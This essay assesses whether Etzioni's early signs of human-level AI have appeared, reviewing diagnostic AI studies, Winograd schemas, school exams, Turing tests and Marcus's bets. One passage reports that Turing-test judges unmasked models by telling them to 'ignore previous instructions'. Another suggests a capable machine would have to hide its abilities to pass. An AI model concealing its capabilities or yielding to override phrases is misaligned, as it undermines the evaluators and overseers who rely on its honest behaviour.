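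Another *Science* study, by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, gave an older OpenAI model, o1, real records from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when the notes were shortest, the model gave the right or nearly right diagnosis for about two thirds of patients, and two experienced physicians did so for about half. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests such models may already be useful for second opinions, particularly early on, when little is known. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thought the paper excellent but the press release too optimistic. He noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that o1 wrote second opinions and did not make decisions in real time or manage any patients.

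Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, presented 29 standard cases in stages to 21 models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. The poor results are hard to reconcile with o1's success at triage. The scoring may explain some of the difference, since a list can include the right disease and still match poorly with the list in a medical manual. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

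In tests of diagnostic reasoning on written cases, AI has done at least as well as general physicians. No one yet knows how it compares with a team of specialists.

### Getting the story from the patient

The gatekeeper is a much more reliable source than most patients because its answers are truthful, in clinical language and free of memory lapses. In one of Microsoft's cases, a man in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. A direct question from MAI-DxO brought this out, though a real patient might have denied it, and the system reached the right diagnosis after $795 of care. Plain o3's questions never covered hand sanitizer, and it reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of care.

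Google has developed a conversational system called AMIE that interviews patients. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including several measures of empathy. However, text chat suits a language model, and most doctors rarely use it to see patients. Doctors who have to type will also write shorter replies, which can look curt.

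Google then made the simulations harder. In one study, AMIE managed patients over several visits in 100 scenarios, and specialists judged its decisions at least as good as those of 21 doctors. By August 2026 it could hold live video consultations, according to *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026). On video, the system has a patient's face and voice to interpret, though these patients were also simulated.

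On October 8, 2026, *The Lancet* published the first study of Google's AI chatbot AMIE with real patients (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Google, 2026). Patients with urgent complaints chatted with AMIE before seeing a doctor at a primary care clinic, while a physician watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a chat under the safety rules they had set beforehand, but they corrected or added to as many as six of the 98 chats (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026).

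No stops in 98 chats is reassuring only up to a point. If the true rate of dangerous chats were 3%, a run of 98 without one would still happen about one time in twenty:

0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05

So the study can't rule out a rate of three in a hundred, which would be alarming in a busy clinic.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the version released in March, found AMIE and the doctors similar in the overall quality of their diagnoses and treatment plans, although AMIE had access only to the chat, not to medical records. When researchers checked the patients' charts eight weeks later, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one about 90% of the time. The doctors' treatment plans, however, were more practical and cheaper. In *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, a physician's summary of the study, Yesil (2026) concludes that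 AI can take patient histories safely under supervision but that human doctors still write better treatment plans.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The doctors received AMIE's summary before the appointment, which may have improved their diagnoses. The study had no control group of patients who skipped AMIE, all the patients went to one hospital, and Google's parent company paid for the work. Patients who agree to type out their symptoms for a chatbot may also be easier to interview than those who refuse.

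AMIE has passed the medical interview in tests with actors playing patients. Its early results with real patients are good, but it was closely supervised, so it is still well short of passing in regular use.

### When people have the chatbot to themselves

Millions of people already consult chatbots about their health without supervision. A randomized experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford suggests why good scores may not carry over to such use. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to go for help. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

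When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases. They were also right less than half the time about whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay home. They did no better on either question than the people without a model.

The trouble arose partly because participants left out important details and partly because they couldn't tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain and got opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the people, and their results did not predict where people would fail. The same problem may affect every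 study that relies on simulated patients, including Microsoft's and Google's.

The three models were from 2024, and people had to lead the conversation, whereas a doctor would ask about a symptom like a stiff neck without waiting for the patient to mention it. AMIE's developers trained it to ask such questions, and newer general models ask more follow-up questions than these three did, so the gap has probably narrowed. But drawing out what a frightened or confused person doesn't think to mention is what Etzioni meant by interviewing, and the models in this experiment were bad at it.

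Doctors have also had some difficulty benefiting from AI. Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual references. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the physicians seem to have used GPT-4 like a search engine, or stuck with their first idea when its answer differed.

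In a second trial, 92 physicians worked through cases about what to do next once the likely problem was known. GPT-4 raised scores by about 6.5 points, and doctors with access to it did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Neither trial found that doctors with the model clearly outperformed the model alone, which weakens the case for relying on a doctor's sign-off to catch its mistakes. Both trials used written cases, though, and a doctor seeing a patient in person has information that GPT-4 didn't.

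A much larger study, by OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health, compared nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025 at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which reads their notes during the visit and warns them if something looks wrong. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that they felt better. The result is more impressive than a score on written cases because the patients were real, but human clinicians still interviewed and examined them and prescribed their treatment.

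### Practicing without a doctor

A few programs have gone further. In January 2026 Utah let a startup called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state allowed this under a scheme that suspends some rules so that companies can try new uses of AI. A patient answers the system's questions, and it either renews the prescription or refers them to a human doctor.

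The program covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excluded controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Doctronic charged four dollars a renewal and took out malpractice insurance that covered the AI.

Doctronic based its case for the program on its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time but its diagnosis matched only 81% of the time. Either many urgent-care complaints get the same treatment even when the diagnoses differ, or the study used a loose definition of agreement. Matching one doctor's plan also doesn't prove that the AI's plan was right.

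Even a perfect record on renewals would be little evidence that Etzioni's sign has appeared, because a doctor has already met the patient, made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The AI only has to notice when something has changed, such as a new pregnancy or a second drug that interacts with the first. Missing such a change can be fatal, but checking for it is a small part of medicine.

In April 2025, the Shanghai company Synyi AI and a local hospital group opened a clinic in eastern Saudi Arabia where patients described their symptoms to an AI system on a tablet. Human assistants took measurements and images, and the AI proposed a treatment. This arrangement covered nearly the whole visit, and using assistants for the physical examination was sensible. But the AI handled only about 30 respiratory illnesses, and a human doctor reviewed each treatment plan.

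These two programs show how regulators and companies have been limiting either the AI's range of tasks or its authority. Utah let the AI make the final decision on a narrow task, while the Saudi clinic gave it a broader task but left the decision to a doctor. Etzioni's wording requires an AI that can handle a broad range of tasks and is competent enough not to depend on a doctor's review, and neither program has shown both.

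Research on AI doctors has hardly covered several parts of the job. Doctors consult colleagues who disagree with them and who may have seen the patient before. MAI-DxO's five simulated doctors all run on one model, so they share the same gaps in medical knowledge. Doctors also have to notice when a patient can't afford a drug, stops taking it or gets worse, and then change the plan. AMIE has done this only with actors, whose follow-up visits researchers had scripted. Many of the circumstances that nobody anticipates aren't about identifying a disease. For example, a woman may not say how she was hurt while her husband is in the room.

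Liability is a separate obstacle. A doctor who signs a treatment plan is usually liable for it. If no doctor signs, the company must accept liability, as the makers of IDx-DR and Doctronic agreed to do. A company can price that risk for one eye disease or a list of familiar drugs, but pricing it for patients with any medical problem is much harder, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

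Judged by a doctor's whole job, the third canary hasn't appeared in tests or in use. Nobody has tested a system against doctors on a full range of ordinary patients, from the first question to the last follow-up. Microsoft plans a step in that direction with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where MAI-DxO will talk to emergency patients in the waiting room and physicians will assess them independently. EconoTimes reports no start date.

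The obstacles to an AI doctor have changed since 2020, however. Etzioni thought the hard part was "understanding people, language, and medicine". General-purpose models can now diagnose written cases better than generalists, and AMIE can conduct a consultation. Much of the remaining work, such as running trials, writing licensing rules and finding an insurer, is slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A regulator that requires years of data on patient outcomes before granting a full license could easily still be collecting it when human-level AI arrives.

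## Conversation, common sense and school exams

The fourth canary is conversation. Etzioni wrote that it would fall if Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". To show how far off this was, he described an exchange with Alexa in the article that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints. He said that his trophy wouldn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what he should do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one."

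Etzioni said Alexa couldn't reason about the sizes of objects, so it couldn't decide whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag. He found it hard to believe that AI with this problem was about to take over the world. He thought a few minutes of conversation would expose the same weakness in Google's assistant, and that no existing AI even understood whether a jumbo jet would fit through a window.

Etzioni didn't specify how long a substantive dialogue should last or who should judge it. A few minutes were enough to expose Alexa's limits, so a fair reading is that a person should be able to discuss a demanding subject with the assistant for much longer and still find the conversation worthwhile. Englander's summary, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, describes an easier sign: passing limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas, the type of puzzle Etzioni had tried on Alexa. On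 that reading, the sign had appeared before Etzioni published his article.

### How Winograd schemas work

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these puzzles in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. He wanted a test that would be easy to score and hard to pass by bluffing. He named them after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the original example:

The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they [feared/advocated] violence.

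In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about why a council might refuse a permit. In Levesque's own example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, and "it" means the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second.

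Many simple tricks fail on these pairs. For example, a program that always picks the nearest noun will get one version right and the other wrong. The test uses one randomly chosen version of each pair, so any rule that ignores the changed word will be right about half the time.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes two more shortcuts that the rules excluded. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast is also excluded, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. The standard set has 273 sentences, and people get roughly 92% of them right.

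### From guessing to 90 percent

The only formal competition took place in 2016, when six programs attempted 60 similar pronoun problems. The best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on knowledge their developers had added for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

Language models changed this. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google replaced the pronoun with each of the two possible nouns and used a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable. When the sentence is about a trophy not fitting in a suitcase, a model trained on enough text will tend to give "the trophy is too large" a higher probability than "the suitcase is too large", so nobody has to write a rule about containers.

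| Date | System | Score on the standard set |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google's language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on a large set of similar puzzles | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

A reader of Kokotajlo's reply noted that GPT-2 had raised the best score from 63% to 71%, and suggested that Etzioni might not have heard. The 71% figure was also out of date, because researchers at Etzioni's own institute had raised the best score to 90% three months before his article appeared.

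Etzioni may well have known this. His complaint was about Alexa, which was in millions of homes and did fail. So in February 2020, AI had passed this limited version of the Turing test in tests but not in everyday use.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described a conference panelist who was "quite confident" that these scores would not reach 80% or 90% within two years, "regardless of the techniques people use". The best recent result at the time was between 50% and 60%. Yudkowsky wrote that a big breakthrough had arrived unexpectedly a few months later, and linked to a paper reporting up to 70% as an example. He thought the panelist might be getting nervous, with a year left.

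The forecast was correct, since the best score on the full standard set was still 63.7% when the two years ran out in about late 2018. The 70% result may have been less of a breakthrough than it seemed, because the 70% score that Kocijan and colleagues list from that period covers only a modified version of the set, probably a hand-picked part of it. But the first score above 80% on any set of true Winograd schemas came in June 2019, less than a year after the deadline. The same forecast for three years would have been wrong, which fits Yudkowsky's view that experts can say little about AI beyond a year or two.

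### Why the test's creators were not convinced

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Gary Marcus and two others. The paper accepts that machines have largely beaten the test, but argues that the test was flawed and that beating it did not prove machines had common sense.

Several people had warned them. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that people would develop clever brute-force techniques for this one narrow kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could beat the challenge. Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he achieved the 72.5%.

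Kocijan and colleagues think the main mistake was to assume that a machine must solve the puzzles as people do. People seem to use common sense to work out what "they" means, so the creators took a correct answer as a sign of common sense. But a system can learn which words tend to go together without being able to use the same knowledge elsewhere, for example to plan how to pack a suitcase.

The test was also narrower than it looked. Davis and the others used whatever schemas they could come up with, because good ones are hard to write, and the collection hardly touches subjects such as farming, crafts or ethics. Thirty-seven of the 273 sentences had an easy statistical clue. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. The creators had also decided not to make systems explain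 their answers, because they saw no clear way to grade explanations.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues further objected that a model might repeat an answer from its training data instead of working it out, because language models train on much of the web, where the schemas had been public for years. The same objection applies to almost every written test of AI. Elazar and colleagues also thought the scoring was too lenient. A system that gets 90% of the sentences right could get as few as 80% of the pairs right, if each mistake falls in a different pair. When they corrected for these problems, scores dropped significantly.

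There is good evidence against the objection about memorization. The 89% score from June 2019 was on 145 test sentences from a previously unreleased collection, so the system can't have read the answers. People score about 96% on those sentences, so the system was close to but below human level. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data and found 132 of the schemas in it, though in a different format. GPT-3 scored less than 3% lower on the sentences that the check had not flagged.

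This reply doesn't show that the test measures common sense, because new sentences written by the same people in the same style may contain the same accidental clues. The creators seem to be right about the 2019 systems, which had extra training on puzzles of this kind. GPT-3 is harder to dismiss, since it scored nearly as well without that training and could also translate, summarize and write simple code. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's criticisms were about systems with the extra training.

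They proposed replacing the schemas with broader tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day. Marcus has since set harder tests of understanding.

### Fourth-grade science and the SAT

Etzioni had also used school exams to show how little AI could do. In the 2014 essay excerpted by the University of Washington's computer science department, he wrote that programs could not pass fourth-grade science tests or even read elementary school textbooks.

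His own institute then worked on the problem for years. In 2016 it ran a public contest with eighth-grade science questions, and the best entry got 59%. In September 2019 the institute announced that its program, Aristo, had scored more than 90% on questions from New York State's eighth-grade science exam and more than 83% on twelfth-grade questions. Much of the improvement came from the same sort of language models that were solving Winograd schemas that year, so the two results reflect the same advance.

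Aristo answered only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, while a child taking the full exam also has to read diagrams and write answers. But its score of 90% was well above a passing mark, and within five years AI had gone from failing fourth-grade science to doing well on most of what an eighth-grader has to know. Etzioni didn't mention Aristo in his article five months later.

He proposed a harder exam in his October 2020 interview with Stanford HAI. If asked to administer a Turing test, he said, he would begin with the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, "including the essay questions". He would chat about movies and the weather, where the program could fool him with "social gambits", only after it had done well on the SAT. He gave the SAT as an example of something one wouldn't trust GPT-3 with.

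Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section, better than about 93% of test takers, and 700 in math, better than about 89%. OpenAI searched the training data for exam questions, scored each exam with and without the ones it found, and reported the lower result.

GPT-4 did not write the essay, because the College Board had dropped it for most students in 2021. On other writing exams, it got 4 out of 6 on the essays in the GRE, the graduate school entrance exam, which is about average, and 2 out of 5 on two high school English exams that depend heavily on essays. So in March 2023 it met Etzioni's condition for everything except the essay, where it was about as good as an average student or somewhat worse. Models have become much better writers since then and now have little trouble writing a coherent essay.

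### Controlled Turing tests

A short chat is an easier test than the one Etzioni had in mind, and language models have now passed it repeatedly. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge exchange text messages with a person and a machine at once on a split screen. Both tried to convince the judge that they were human, and after five minutes the judge had to decide which one was. Judges who can't tell the difference will pick the machine about half the time, so a machine passes if the share of judges who pick it isn't significantly below 50%.

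The first two experiments used 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games. Each person took turns as judge and witness. Some language models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. A third experiment ran for fifteen minutes with 205 new participants.

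| Machine | Length | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
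| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The test included ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention. If they had guessed at random, ELIZA too would have scored about 50%. Its 23% score is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because some judges picked it as the human for being too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Judges found GPT-4.5 more human than people. They can only compare a witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit that idea better than a stranger who types dull answers. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that by the test's logic no machine should score above 50%, and that such experiments show only that developers can optimize AI for a very simple version of the test. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also vary in how human they seem.

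The models' dependence on a persona is a more serious weakness, because a person wrote the persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, avoided this by having ChatGPT write the instructions itself. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail, because it had probably been trained on relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish is very different from the formal written language. Of the 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly, and three were too unsure to count.

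The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each. The sample is also small. The judges were right 17 times out of 33, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. The researchers also told the model how long to make each answer so that it matched the human's, which removed one possible clue for the judges.

Many of the Finnish judges treated colloquial language as proof of a human writer, but they were right in only two of the 23 rounds where they did so. Questions about the known strengths and weaknesses of language models worked better. Similarly, Jones and Bergen's judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though the judges who tried this may simply have been more skillful. Most judges in that study made small talk, and knowledge and reasoning questions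 came up in only 12% of games.

### The test Etzioni would have set

Etzioni would have accepted passing a true Turing test as proof of human-level AI, but these results don't qualify because the judges were not the methodical experts he had in mind. He agreed with the journalist John Markoff that the test, as people usually run it, is "a test of human gullibility".

He was not necessarily making the test harder than Turing had, because Turing didn't set a five-minute limit. According to *Who are you?* (2026), that figure comes from a separate prediction about machines in about 2000. Turing's criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman.

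Nobody has published a test like Etzioni's with a current model. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges and sessions of an hour or more to future work. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the main proposed tests of general intelligence, but for Turing's game it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

Such a test might now give a misleading answer, because a very capable machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass. Etzioni wanted the program to do well on the SAT and also to "make the same mistakes that humans make". In 2020 a judge would have caught the machine by finding something it couldn't do. Today a judge could ask for a proof in number theory, a sonnet in Finnish and a diagnosis, and become suspicious when the witness managed all three in a minute. Jones and Bergen's judges were already unusually accurate when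 they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something.

So a machine could match people at every cognitive task and still fail because nobody had trained it to pretend. Passing would be much stronger evidence than failing. But Etchemendy doubted that a test of any fixed length could settle the matter, because the machine might use tricks the judge hadn't thought of. A text conversation also can't show whether a system could do a job for six months.

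### Whether the fourth canary has fallen

Etzioni's canary required much less than a true Turing test. The assistant had to hold a substantive dialogue, but it didn't have to pass for human. AI assistants have met that standard, both in tests and in use.

The chats in the Turing experiments are poor evidence for this, since most were about hobbies and the weather. Ordinary use is better evidence. Nathaniel Craig's work with GPT-6 Astra on the Standard Model was a dialogue on a rich topic. People with no special training discuss tax law, Roman history or their own code with similar models for an hour at a time. Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models in 2025. Models probably became capable of such dialogue between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and March 2023, when it released GPT-4, about three years after Etzioni's article.

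Alexa is a voice assistant, and machines still pass for human less easily in speech than in text. In the spoken Turing test in *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges thought the best English-speaking system was human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real people. Most of the systems tested are now old, and an assistant can say something worthwhile even if its voice sounds artificial.

A skeptic could accept all this and still deny that the models understand what they are saying. Etzioni said in the Stanford interview that GPT-3 did not understand even one sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. Etchemendy added that it had needed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. He said 57 billion times more, but the true figure is a few hundred times, since GPT-3 trained on roughly 300 billion word fragments and he estimated that a person takes in up to a billion words.

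That difference is still enormous, so good conversation doesn't prove that machines learn as efficiently as people do. A child can start using a word after hearing it once. But Etzioni's threshold was about what the assistant could do, and he conceded in the same interview that machines might reach intelligence in a different way.

The conversation sign is stronger evidence than the Winograd scores because it is harder to dismiss as a trick. The 2019 systems that got 90% on the pronoun puzzles could do little else. A single model can now hold these conversations, write software, diagnose illnesses from written cases and run experiments. But better language models also drove much of the progress in medicine and AI research, so this sign adds less evidence than an independent one would.

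## Gary Marcus's task lists and the wagers on them

Gary Marcus has proposed his own tests for AI, set dates for them, and bet money on the results. He was one of the critics who argued that machines had beaten the Winograd schemas without gaining common sense. He is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, and he founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He thinks deep learning is one useful tool among many, and that human-level AI will also need programs that reason with explicit symbols.

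Etzioni wanted signs that would appear well before human-level AI, whereas Marcus wanted to test claims that it had arrived. A machine that passed most of Marcus's tests would therefore come too late to serve as a warning. His individual tasks can still work as warning signs, because AI should be able to do some of them before the rest.

### Five tasks for Elon Musk

In May 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. The next day, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Musk had been promising since 2015 that self-driving cars were about two years away. Marcus blamed the delay on rare situations, which also worried Etzioni. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla summoned by its owner had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus also argued that nobody had a reliable way to build complex cognitive systems.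 He said that fixing one fault often created another, and that when a deep-learning system failed, engineers could do little except add data and retrain it.

He took AGI to mean flexible, general intelligence "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". With Ernest Davis, his co-author on the Winograd paper, he had worked out some practical tests of this. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do any of the following:

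- **Film.** Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them.
- **Novels.** Read a novel and reliably answer the same kinds of questions, going beyond the literal text.
- **Cooking.** Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- **Code.** Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together.
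- **Proofs.** Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed three of the five tasks. A week after Marcus made the original offer, Musk had not replied. Other people soon joined Marcus's side of the wager, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) announced the new total. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three tasks, which seems fair for a test of general intelligence.

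Marcus arranged the tasks from the easiest for most people to the ones that need the most expertise. AI's progress on them has been closer to the opposite order. Converting proofs is now its clearest success, but no robot can walk into a stranger's kitchen and cook dinner. If cooking stays out of reach, Musk's side would need AI to convert proofs and do two of the other three tasks by the end of 2029.

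### The bet with Miles Brundage

When Musk later predicted AI smarter than any one human, Marcus issued a much larger challenge in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, with a deadline at the end of 2025. No such AI appeared by then. In December 2024, Marcus found someone willing to bet, Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. Brundage expected fast progress, but he also thought there should be ways to slow AI development.

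Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Someone who cares only about the money breaks even on Brundage's side when the chance p of winning satisfies:

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

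That gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. The stakes are a little lower than this suggests, because both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Marcus also asked readers not to infer his own beliefs from the odds. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would complete more than two of Marcus's earlier five tasks before 2030, so they seem to have doubted the deadline or the harder new tasks more than they doubted AI.

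A panel that Marcus and Brundage both agree on will decide the bet. The judges have broad discretion and can take months. They have to decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can therefore count even if nobody has done it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on robot hardware, which removed the kitchen task and kept the other four from 2022.

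The panel has not ruled. The table gives a provisional assessment.

| Task | Best evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Models answer questions about long videos, but their reliability on a whole new film is unclear | Arguable |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Models follow the plots of whole books and discuss the characters' motives | Arguable |
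| Write engaging biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious hallucinations | Models write fluently and can look up sources, but still make factual errors | Arguable |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra beat human performance on most levels of a set of unfamiliar puzzle games | Arguable |
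| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Models draft briefs, and software can check that the cases exist | Arguable |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents have built much larger programs, with some faults | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction with little or no human involvement | No known example | Not met |
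| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | No known example | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance | Arguable |
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Claude and a mathematician put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into 17 million lines of checkable code | Met |

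To win, Brundage needs at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries, because the other seven tasks are one short of the eight he needs. By the table's assessment, he would have exactly eight if the judges decided every arguable case in his favor.

### The evidence on the tasks

The bet originally called for "arbitrary" proofs. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to how the challenge was set up and discussed it with Davis, and Marcus and Brundage then adopted a more definite test. An AI program would have to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers could rely only on results already in computer-checked libraries, or on results that a limited amount of extra reading would connect to those libraries.

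Requiring success on all twenty papers is stricter than it sounds. A program with an independent 95% chance of success on each paper would get a perfect score only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It would need a success rate of nearly 97% per paper to have an even chance of a perfect score.

No one has published a result on this exact test, so calling the task met is a judgment about feasibility. That judgment rests mainly on the Riemann proof, which is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. The proof is about eight times as long as Lean's main library, mathlib, which has a little over two million lines. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge must therefore have converted into Lean a great deal of mathematics that mathlib lacked. A system that can do this should be able to handle 20 papers that stay close to the library.

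The main doubt about code is whether AI can write it reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that in early 2026 agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and moved a very large game to a new platform, "not perfectly". Those jobs would have taken people weeks or months. Of 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted a similar gap for the end of the year. Its author expected AI to have a 50% chance of completing jobs that would take a person years or decades, if they needed few new ideas and were easy to check. For a 90% chance, the jobs would have to be ones that take a person only hours or days.

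Human programmers also rarely write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. If the judges insist on "bug-free" code, they will hold AI to a higher standard than software companies hold their staff. Requiring error-free obituaries would likewise set a higher standard than the New York Times meets, since it prints corrections to its own.

Citing cases that don't exist is the most embarrassing failure in legal briefs, and one of the easiest to prevent. A program can look up every case in a database before anyone files the brief, and the bet's terms seem to allow a system to be tailored in this way. It is harder to check that a real case supports the argument. Of the reading and writing tasks, the one on novels is probably the closest to a clear pass. An outside review, *2025 in AI predictions*, judged that AI could "perhaps" do that task by the end of 2025 but could not do any four of the ten. Models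 have improved a great deal since.

The evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it, or 99% with a special software setup, according to the organization that runs the benchmark, quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). The model beat human performance on 96% of the levels. But the games are small and abstract, while Marcus and Brundage's wording, "almost any new video game", would include fast games with large three-dimensional worlds.

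The creative tasks have the least evidence. *Hurtling through 2026* set a somewhat similar test, making an outstanding text adventure or visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. The author asked two leading AI models whether AI had passed, and both answered that it pretty clearly hadn't.

### Human level or beyond it

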